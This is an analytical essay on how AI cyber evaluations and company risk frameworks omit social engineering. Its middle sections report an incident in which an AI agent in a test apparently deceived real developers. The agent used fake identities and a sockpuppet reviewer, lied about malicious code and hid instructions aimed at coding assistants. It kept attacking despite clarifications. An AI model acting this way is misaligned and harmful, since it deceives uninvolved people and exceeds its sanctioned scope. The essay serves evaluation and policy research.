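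### What these studies leave unmeasured

No AI system in these experiments tried to get a working employee to grant real access. The email trials ended at the click, and the voice experiment used invented passwords. The experiments also did not compare an AI caller with a skilled human caller on the same kind of target, so they don't show how much a model would help criminals who can already make such calls.

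The deceptions were also short. The longest persuasion conversations ran to ten exchanges, while Jia Tan spent more than a year gaining the trust of the XZ Utils maintainer. None of this research measures whether a model could keep up a false identity with a real person for months, recruit an employee willing to take a bribe, or persuade a stranger to carry out part of a plan. The evidence on older adults and voice calls comes from models that newer ones have replaced, so it is better evidence of what was already possible than of the current limits.

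Some of this could be tested. Companies already hire security testers to call their help desks, and a group of companies could agree to include an AI caller. Each company would tell its staff at the start of the year that test calls may come at any time. Its help desk would then receive calls in random order from an AI system, a professional tester and a control caller who gives a false name but has no prepared story. All three would have the same facts about the employee they were impersonating. A call would succeed if the help desk reset the account, and a supervisor would cancel the reset before anyone could use it.

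Such a trial would need several hundred calls to compare the AI system with the professional, and more than the formula gives, because employees at the same desk follow the same rules and talk to each other. Researchers would have to stop calling a desk once someone there recognised a test. The results would apply only to the kinds of company that took part and to the version of the model tested.

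## Check what technical cyber tests leave out

Until someone runs a trial like that, developers will mostly support inability claims with technical cyber tests. If a test includes nobody to deceive, a model that would have got in by deceiving someone fails it.

### What the tests contain

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks range in difficulty from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

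These tasks test skills in isolation, so AISI also builds cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

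Other tests use real software. In Google's Big Sleep project, an AI agent found a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in a widely used program. The table below shows whom, if anyone, the model could deceive in each of the main types of test.

| Test | What the model works on | What counts as success | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | A target system with a weakness | Finding the hidden string | None |
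| Exploit-finding | A real program | Finding a flaw that an attacker could use | None |
| Knowledge benchmark | Questions about hacking | Correct answers | None |
| Uplift study | A person's hacking task | The person does better with the model | Users, but no targets |
| Cyber range | A simulated network | Steps completed | None in AISI's description |

AISI describes its ranges as machines and network segments, and mentions no employees, help desk or inbox that anyone reads. It acknowledges that the ranges lack active defenders and defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. It plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response, which would make the ranges harder to attack but would not add employees who might let an intruder in by mistake.

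Leaving out social engineering weakens negative results much more than positive ones. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. That conclusion holds however the attacker gained access, but a failure on the same cyber range would not show whether the model could succeed through social engineering.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to cover attacks from beginning to end. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains. For each stage of a chain, they considered how much time, effort and knowledge human attackers have needed, and how easily an attacker can repeat the stage on many targets. A stage that is very demanding is a bottleneck. Evaluators should concentrate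 on the bottlenecks, because a model that makes one much easier could make attacks worthwhile that weren't before.

By this reasoning, evaluators should test social engineering. Rodriguez and colleagues list sophisticated social engineering, vulnerability research and exploit development among the stages whose cost has kept less skilled attackers out. But the areas they name for their 50 new challenges are reconnaissance, operational security, exploiting vulnerabilities and developing malware. The list may not be complete, but none of these areas requires the model to get a person to do something.

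An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not carry out an attack from beginning to end or significantly assist with high-impact attacks. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second also needs evidence about persuasion, because a skilled group may want a model only for that.

### Does a capability score measure risk?

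Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a test score covers only part of a risk assessment, which must also estimate how often attackers would use the capability and how much damage they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, needs little expertise or helps them avoid defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people it enables to carry out attacks.

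Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, so their argument is partly a case against adding social engineering to the tests. They expected that if language models were making phishing easier, reports of it would rise after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaints centre saw no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop that it attributed to the closure of a provider of free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email probably isn't what limits phishing.

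Cormac Herley has argued that scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

The argument is persuasive about mass email, but less so about intrusions into a particular organisation. An intruder who wants one particular account has no reason to put off sceptical people, and can phone a help desk without needing a fake website. The figures also count reported attacks, so they wouldn't show whether each attack had become more effective.

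Adoption rates matter when a person decides whether to use a model, but much less when a model acts on its own, because it can choose a method that no criminal group has adopted.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested models on 100 questions that an attacker might ask an AI assistant. They sorted the questions by MITRE ATT&CK tactic, and a question could belong to more than one. Of the 100 questions, 23 concerned avoiding defences and 3 concerned reconnaissance, but none concerned initial access. Their judgement that this use of AI poses a moderate risk is therefore little evidence about how much a model helps an attacker get in.

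### The July 2026 incident

AISI's incident of 25–28 July 2026 shows what a model may do when a range contains no people but is connected to the internet. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in its 35 runs.

The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI hasn't established that it tested the models under matching conditions, so these percentages aren't a fair comparison. Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent, which spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real project.

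The agent's task was to get into a simulated company network. It searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for words related to the exercise's theme. One project's name matched, which led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in the simulated network's records. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent planned to put malicious code into software that one of them maintained, then wait for a machine in the simulated network to install the update. According to The Hacker News, every step in this reasoning was wrong.

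The agent researched both developers and used past code changes to estimate when its target would be online. It then proposed a change that combined a real bug fix with hidden malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and publicly warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent argued with him, altered the code and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. A second account controlled by the agent then posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and the agent's first account thanked it for the independent check.

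The agent planned to post the second account's message a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would not look coordinated, according to a summary of its reasoning that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report.

Demir told Reuters that he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

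The agent also wrote to both developers directly under invented identities. It sent them five file transfers, two containing malicious files and three meant to persuade the recipient to accept the code. It hid instructions in a bug report, intended for developers' AI coding assistants to follow. After Demir's challenge, it considered returning under a new identity. For GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the model setting up attack infrastructure on public services and mentions no attempt to persuade anyone.

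AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Demir's doubts support that judgement. He was right and technically competent, yet a false identity backed by a false witness made him less sure. He could settle the question by running the code, but a help-desk employee usually can't test a caller's story so directly.

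The project was unrelated to the exercise, so the agent's score would presumably have been the same if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code. AISI learned of the attempt on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself for such behaviour during the runs. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour, and later helped GitHub remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted.

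### How far the conditions explain it

Because the classifiers were off and the agents had open internet access, the incident is weak evidence of how often the public versions would do this. Willison was not at all surprised that agents set up this way attacked real targets. But a claim that a model cannot break into systems has to be true even under these conditions.

The faulty prompts are a better reason for caution, because they probably made the agent more likely to choose deception, though they wouldn't have made it better at deceiving people.

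It is harder to settle whether the agent knew the people were real. iTnews reports that the agent judged GitHub probably genuine but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which repeated part of the incident in a simulation so that nothing could reach the internet.

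Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took one such summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

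Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. About four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 in 25 runs. The experiment began when the agent was already about to attack, and "continuing" included preparing an attack, so these rates don't show how often it would choose this route from the start.

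When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project in 90% of its answers and the maintainer's invitation to contribute in 49%, though both are common among real developers. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, although they had no access to the training data.

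These answers aren't direct evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic first concluded that its models attacked real systems in other cyber tests because they mistook those systems for simulations. It now thinks it shouldn't have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements alone. But the experiment shows that telling Mythos 5 the truth about its target was not enough to stop it.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic separately replayed the run from the AISI incident, starting from a particular point, and that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The attack was therefore not a fluke for Mythos 5 once it had reached that point. As of late October, independent confirmation was still to come, and AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, an organisation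 that evaluates AI models, so that METR could do its own review.

### A model may choose a route that the test doesn't measure

If the agent had been confined to the range, the test would have produced only a score, and nobody would have known that the agent was inclined to deceive people. Small tests can miss such behaviour even when the agent has internet access. If one in 43 Mythos 5 runs turned into a long campaign against real people, an evaluator would have about a 21% chance (1 − (42/43)^10) of seeing at least one in 10 runs, the number AISI gave Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. A 95% chance would require about 127 runs.

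More than one model does this. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges that each started with a summary of failed attempts. A model could create a fake identity, influence a human reviewer or deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The people and websites were simulated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs and influenced a reviewer in 11, and might have done so more often if it hadn't kept reaching the limit on how much text it could process.

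These percentages measure willingness, not ability. When Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. To find out whether such a model could succeed, evaluators would have to permit deception inside the exercise and instruct the model to try it.

Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. These obstacles are closer to inability, but a criminal using the model could provide the account.

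Evaluators can learn something without redesigning their tests by reading the transcripts of failed runs and counting the attempts to reach or deceive a person. iTnews reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts. But such searches can miss cases. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its models had reached real systems and found three, then later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. A search also finds nothing if the model had no means of contacting anyone and never wrote about wanting to.

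### Whether to put people in the ranges

AISI used to treat internet access as a default for these ranges but now requires evaluators to justify it. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that future evaluations will run without internet access. AISI (2026) also says test environments must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

Barring contact with real people is right. Demir and the two developers never agreed to take part, and anyone who installed the altered software could have been harmed. Instructions can't replace isolation, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after the researchers told it not to.

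On a closed cyber range with no staff, no model can get in by deception, so a model could become far more persuasive without any change in its score. The planned defences would make this worse, because a model that fails against a well-defended network may look safer even though it never had the chance to try the easiest way in. The tests will continue to leave out deception unless evaluators add consenting people or simulated staff.

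Simulated staff would cost less. A range could include a help desk that resets a password whenever a message contains the right employee number and manager's name, which the model could find elsewhere in the range. This would test whether the model tries asking for a reset, collects the facts it needs and uses the access it gets. Every model would face the same rule, so evaluators could compare their scores. The test wouldn't show whether the model could convince a person, for the same reasons that simulated victims are weak evidence.

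To measure how people respond to a model's requests, evaluators need volunteers. Keeping them at their desks would be expensive for runs that last more than a day. Evaluators could instead save a run when the model sends its request, show the request to many volunteers, and continue the run from each kind of answer. The volunteers could reply through a mail system with no outside connection. They would know they were in a study, but their answers would still be better evidence than a rule the evaluators invented.

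One good objection to adding people is that models may recognise simulated staff. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its simulated challenge runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. A model that recognises the simulation may treat the help desk as a puzzle, or not bother to deceive it. Another good objection is that developers could train a model to deceive, even unintentionally, by including a range that scores deception in its training data. Evaluators should keep such ranges separate from training.

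During the incident, Mythos 5 argued that exercise designers plant invented people for the model to attack. If evaluators start doing this, the argument will sometimes be correct, and models will have more reason to think a real person is simulated. Anthropic concedes that before its own incidents, it had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

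These objections bear more on how evaluators should add people to a test than on whether they should. Simulated staff give an imperfect measure of social engineering, but without them a cyber range doesn't measure it at all. Evaluators should put the staff on a network with no outside connection and list in the instructions exactly whom the model may contact. They can then count any attempt to reach someone else as a separate result, without putting that person at risk.

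## Decide which risk category social engineering belongs to

Suppose evaluators add staff to a cyber range, and a model talks one of them into resetting a password. The developer then has to decide which risk category this result counts toward. AI companies sort dangerous abilities into categories, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and set a threshold for each at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The choice of category therefore affects which team tests for deception, which results cause concern and what the company has to do about them.

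Social engineering could belong to cyber capability, because intruders use it to break in, or to persuasion, because it works on people. It could also be a separate skill. Each classification is reasonable, but the choice affects what evidence a developer can use.

### What it takes for one category to cover another

A developer can file social engineering under any heading it likes. An inability claim depends on whether the tests under that heading are evidence about social engineering. A test covers the skill if a low score implies failure at it:

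low score on the test ⇒ failure at social engineering

Every model that is good at social engineering must score high on the test. One model that deceives people well but scores low would refute this. A model that scores high but deceives badly would not, because an inability claim relies only on low scores.

Even if hacking and deception abilities are correlated, a model that is weak at hacking can still be good at deception. Suppose many models take a test of each ability, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5. About 12% of the models with below-average hacking scores would still be in the top quarter at deception, compared with 25% if the abilities were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.8, the share would still be nearly 4%. These correlations are hypothetical, and the real one is unknown.

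Whether weak technical skill rules out social engineering also depends on the kind of deception. A low programming score can show that a model couldn't carry out pretexting like Jia Tan's, which relied on contributing useful code, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't deceive a help desk over the phone.

### As part of cyber capability

Security professionals have long treated deception as an ordinary attack technique, and MITRE ATT&CK lists phishing alongside software exploits. The security technologist Bruce Schneier says in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* that "All the attackers we talk about use deception". The article also quotes AISI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, which calls social engineering "a recognised component of cyber tradecraft".

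The AI Security Institute (AISI) used that phrase in passing, to explain that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, not to classify a test result. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security and human influence as separate areas of testing. AISI can regard deception as tradecraft without contradicting itself if it measures deception outside its cyber security tests, or not at all.

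AI companies also treat people as a security weakness when they protect their own models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends extra security for models with dangerous capabilities, to guard against insiders and well-resourced outsiders. Its examples include background checks, identity verification and teams dedicated to insider risk. A company that defends its own model against attacks through people has little reason to ignore such attacks when it assesses what the model could do to others.

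These are good reasons to call social engineering a cyber capability, but they don't make a low score on a technical test evidence of inability. In voice and email trials in 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already deceiving people, although no model could yet complete an expert capture-the-flag task. But neither trial gained access to a real account, and models of that period could solve easier hacking tasks.

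If a developer treats social engineering as part of cyber capability, it therefore has to add a test of deception to its cyber tests.

### As an application of persuasion

Social engineering works on people, but many intrusions involve little persuasion in the ordinary sense. A low score on a persuasion test is therefore not enough to show that a model would fail at social engineering.

The Co-op's intruders only had to answer security questions, Coinbase's attackers bribed support agents and didn't need to deceive them, and North Korea's planted workers kept their jobs by doing the work. Models that score low on a test of changing political opinions could still do any of these things.

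Persuasion thresholds can also be far too high to catch social engineering. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, originally included persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi quotes the highest of the old thresholds, Critical, which required a model to produce content that could convince "almost anyone" to act. An intruder needs to convince only one person, so a model could be far below this threshold and still get into a large company.

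### As a skill of its own

The argument for treating social engineering as a separate skill is that it combines abilities that the other categories keep apart. An intruder has to research the target, take on an identity that suits it, and then use whatever the person gives them. The Mythos 5 agent tried to combine these abilities in July 2026. According to AISI, it also used the Tor anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. One agent in the incident left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did. A false identity can therefore remain useful after the run in which a model created it.

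If each ability were necessary, a developer could show inability by proving that the model lacks one of them. A model that can't find out who works at a company can't impersonate an employee, however well it talks. But this works only when nobody else can supply the missing ability. When a person misuses a model, the developer has to rule out the ability that person would need from it, which is often the ability to hold the conversation.

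Treating social engineering as one skill also has a weakness, because phishing, long pretexting, bribery and getting hired under a false name require different abilities. A single "social engineering score" could repeat the mistake of treating a hacking score as evidence of how well a model can deceive people over the phone.

For testing, the separate-skill view is the best of the three, provided that evaluators test each kind of deception the risk model includes. Testing social engineering separately doesn't require another risk category. When a deception is meant to gain access to a system, the harm is the same as in any other intrusion, so the test result should count towards the cyber threshold. A fraud like Arup's, in which nobody breaks into anything, needs a threshold that also covers financial loss.

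### How companies' frameworks place it

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, collects its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026.

| Company | Words closest to social engineering | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" | The technical route only |
| Anthropic | "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Either route, though all the examples are technical |
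| Google DeepMind | "high impact cyber attacks" | Either route |
| Meta | "scaled long form fraud and scams" | Fraud, as a cyber outcome |
| Microsoft | "phishing, or social engineering attacks" | The human route, at the Medium level |
| OpenAI | "end-to-end cyber operations" | Either route, with a technical alternative |

Microsoft is the only one of the six to name social engineering, and it places it at its second-lowest level, alongside low-skilled attackers and "low-level" attacks. Its examples at the High level are new exploits and complex malware, although it also allows for other techniques. The attack on M&S began with an impersonation, which suggests that this ranking is too low given the harm a good deception can lead to.

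Meta defines its thresholds by outcome rather than by skill. One is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network that is "fully patched" and has a second login check. M&S's intruders got past that kind of check by impersonation, so a model could reach this threshold by deceiving staff. Another is widespread economic damage through fraud. A case like Arup's fits that kind of harm, though a single case wouldn't be widespread. Outcome thresholds avoid the question of which category a skill belongs to, but the Forum notes that developers find it hard to define and test realistic scenarios for them.

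The Forum's advice is inconsistent about deception. It lists social engineering among six skills that evaluations currently test, and says simulations can measure whether a model persuades a victim to open a malicious attachment or reveal security information. But the five abilities it says may be strong signs that a model has reached a threshold are planning attacks, finding zero-day exploits (which use flaws unknown to the software's maker), developing complex malware, gaining higher permissions inside a system and attacking a hardened target autonomously. Deceiving people isn't on that list, although it could help with planning attacks, gaining permissions and attacking hardened targets. The Forum also advises companies to consult Mandiant's M-Trends report when they model threats, and the 2026 edition ranks voice phishing second among the known ways attackers get in.

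### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind has a separate level for each kind of risk. Its cyber domain covers models that assist in the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of an attack. Persuading an employee to reset a password is preparation in the ordinary sense, so social engineering fits in this domain. A model reaches the cyber level when it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

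*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the other level, for harmful manipulation, in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, again resulting in severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory.

A deceived help-desk employee fits this description badly. The deception changes the employee's belief about who is calling, but it may not change their behaviour, because they reset passwords all day. A phishing email that gets one click involves hardly any interaction with the model. Google DeepMind also argues against stricter security for such models, partly because harm from manipulation happens more slowly. That may be true of harm to public opinion, but at the Co-op the intruders began to misuse the account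 about an hour after the reset.

The April 2026 version added lower thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, notes that these thresholds cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. An intrusion by deception that does significant harm therefore has no threshold of its own. The post also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement and for not explaining how "significant" and "severe" harm differ in practice. This leaves Google to decide whether an attack on the scale of M&S's would count as severe, and which level, if any, covers the deception that starts such an attack.

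### OpenAI drops persuasion, then brings part of it back

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, which no longer include persuasion. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework. It also introduced research categories for abilities that might become dangerous, such as long-range autonomy and intentional underperformance, but didn't include persuasion.

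OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion was that its risks don't fit the company's definition of severe harm. thezvi found this unconvincing and asked o3, an OpenAI model, to assess the argument. It recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. o3's assessment is hardly independent evidence, but the criticism is reasonable when applied to intrusions. OpenAI may be right that shifts in opinion rarely cause sudden, severe harm, but access to a company's network can cause it.

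Dropping persuasion would matter less if OpenAI counted deception as a cyber capability, which its thresholds allow. A model reaches the High level if it can automate either end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Deception could help with the first but not the second, and in practice OpenAI has emphasised the second. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level, and explained this as the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems.

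The choice of category also matters for models that act on their own. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the second version, only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer doesn't want. If OpenAI treats deception as persuasion, a model that deceives people well but hacks badly won't trigger those safeguards. This doesn't matter for Astra, which has already reached the threshold, but it could for a smaller model.

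OpenAI has since taken up manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. That framework has separate risk tiers for cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover manipulation, remains the foundation of its approach. The GovAI post approves of Google DeepMind keeping everything in a single framework.

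OpenAI's position may change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical threshold to classify Astra. A safety argument that cites the framework should state which version it uses.

### The EU code and California's law

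OpenAI wrote its governance document in response to two sets of rules. One is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code lists four systemic risks for developers of the most advanced models to assess, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The code places deception under manipulation, but that category covers distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A finance director might count as one of those decision-makers, but a help-desk employee probably wouldn't. The code's description of cyber offence refers to large-scale, sophisticated attacks and gives technical examples such as automated vulnerability discovery, though it also mentions increasing the scale of attacks, which automated phishing could do. A company could follow both descriptions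 closely and never test whether its model can trick people into giving it access to a network.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a catastrophic risk by its result: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. It then lists the kinds of conduct that count. One is conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law expressly includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting property by lying to its owner.

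This largely removes the need to choose a category when a model acts alone. A model that tricks an employee into giving it network access may be committing a cyberattack, and one that tricks an employee into paying it is committing theft. A developer can't rule out both with hacking tests alone. But this part of the law doesn't cover a criminal who directs a model, because a person is in charge. The financial threshold is also very high. Arup's $25.6 million loss was about a fortieth of the threshold, and M&S's estimated loss of £300 million also falls well short.

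### How a gap opens between two tests

A developer might have a cyber team and a manipulation team. The cyber team tests the model on a cyber range with no staff, and the model fails to break in. The manipulation team measures how much the model changes people's opinions and finds a modest effect. Each team can reasonably assume that the other has dealt with social engineering. The table compares what a model needs for an impersonation call with what each test measures.

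| What the caller needs | Range without staff | Test of changed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a particular employee | Only if the designers put them in the range | No |
| A convincing imitation of that employee | No | No |
| Answers to the listener's doubts | No | Yes |
| A routine request that the listener grants | No | No |
| Ability to use the new login | Yes, if the test starts with an account | No |

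Two low scores together are better evidence than either alone. They would be enough if the tests measured, between them, every ability the call requires, and if low scores meant that an indispensable one was missing. But neither test measures imitation or the handling of a routine request, and these may be the abilities that matter most.

The gap matters because, under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the company's levels is acceptable for release on the grounds that it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. That is an inability claim, and it assumes that the levels and their tests cover every dangerous ability.

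The company's published research shows how an impersonation call could be missed, because it falls between Rodriguez and colleagues' hacking challenges and Akbulut and colleagues' studies of manipulation. Google DeepMind's 2024 test of whether a model could get people to follow a link or run code is much closer to such a call, and the company may run further tests that it hasn't published. The solution is to assign that kind of test to one of the two levels and use its result there.

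Calling deception a cyber risk doesn't guarantee that a company's safeguards will catch it. The Frontier Model Forum gives examples of how developers can train models to refuse cyber misuse and build filters to detect it. The examples involve threats such as exploit code, ransomware and backdoors, and none mentions phishing or impersonation. A filter for exploit code is unlikely to flag a polite request for a password reset. The Forum also describes programmes that give vetted security professionals access to stronger capabilities, and warns that applicants can fabricate their credentials. An intruder might therefore use pretexting to get that access.

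### Would every fluent model count as dangerous?

One could object that if persuasive ability counted as cyber capability, nearly every current language model would be a dangerous cyber tool, since nearly all write fluently. A threshold that almost every model reaches can't distinguish the risky ones. Companies might respond by restricting harmless uses, such as writing sales emails, or by ignoring the threshold.

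The objection is right about fluency, which is why the threshold should depend on access. Evaluators should count how often a model gets someone to reset an account, run a program or approve a code change, rather than how many words it produces or what share of people call it convincing. A model can then score high without eloquence if it finds the right staff number and asks for the reset at a busy time, and an eloquent model still scores zero if it can't get past a call-back rule.

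Models can write good phishing emails, yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed, which also suggests that fluency alone shouldn't trigger the strongest safeguards. Microsoft's Medium rating for low-level phishing makes sense for help with writing messages. A model that regularly gets account resets from trained staff, across many companies, could belong at a higher level, depending also on how much it adds to what the attacker could do without it.

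A measure based on access might still put many existing models over a low threshold. That would be inconvenient, but not an error in the measure. If an ordinary model can get into accounts by phone, its developer can't claim that it lacks this ability, and has to argue that safeguards prevent misuse or that the model is weak at the later steps of an attack.

A more serious difficulty is that a trial with real help desks takes far more work than a capture-the-flag task. Developers can reduce that work by running real trials only on models that do well in simulations, provided they have checked those simulations against people at least once. A developer that has neither run a real trial nor checked its simulations has no score for social engineering, and should list it as untested under its cyber threshold rather than count the missing result as a low one.

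## Estimate the two routes together

An assessor who has one result for hacking and another for deceiving people still has to combine them, because an intruder needs only one way in. The simplest formula for the chance P that an attack on a particular target succeeds is:

P = [1 − (1 − t)(1 − h)] × s

Here t is the chance of getting in by the technical route, h is the chance of getting in by the human route, and s is the chance of finishing the attack after getting in. Both routes fail with probability (1 − t)(1 − h), so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one works.

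The human route usually allows many attempts, since an intruder can write to or call one employee after another. If each of n attempts gives the intruder usable access with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

h = 1 − (1 − p)^n

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking in through software (t = 0.01) and a 10% chance of finishing the attack once inside (s = 0.1). It sends messages to 100 employees, and each message has a 2% chance of giving it usable access (p = 0.02).

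The chance that all 100 messages fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so h is about 0.87. Adding the technical route leaves the model's probability of getting in at about 0.87. Multiplying by s gives a P of about 0.087. An assessor who ignored social engineering would calculate 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is 87 times smaller. Across 1,000 such companies, that assessor would expect one successful attack instead of 87.

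The result depends heavily on n. If the company's security staff stop the campaign after 10 attempts, h falls to about 0.18 and P to about 0.019.

The risk that deception adds also depends on s, because P can never be higher than s. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of finishing the attack from inside, deceiving people adds almost nothing to the risk, so the developer doesn't need to estimate h. But s may no longer be tiny for the most capable models. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on AISI's 32-step range are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, although the rate against a real, defended company would presumably be lower. With s at 0.3, the example gives a P of 0.26.

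A small s is not reassuring when the deceived person performs the harmful act. Arup's employee made the transfers himself, so the fraudsters had little left to do but collect the money. For an attack like that, s is close to 1 and P is close to h.

### Where the formula can mislead

Attempts on the same company tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that at one company in five the help desk resets passwords for anyone who sounds plausible, so that p is 0.1, while at the other four the software blocks such resets and p is zero. The average p is 2%, but 100 attempts on each company would almost certainly include a success at the lax one and would always fail at the others, so the average h is 0.2 rather than 0.87. Differences between employees at one company raise h slightly instead. If 20 of 100 employees each have a 10% chance of falling for a message and the other 80 never do, h is about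 0.88. Assuming independence overestimates h when something affects every attempt at once, such as a company rule or an unconvincing story.

The success of a phishing email can depend heavily on its story. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed simulated phishing emails that UCSD Health, a large Californian health system, sent to its own staff. A message about their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about vacation policy got 30.8%. A model that can try several stories depends less on any one of them.

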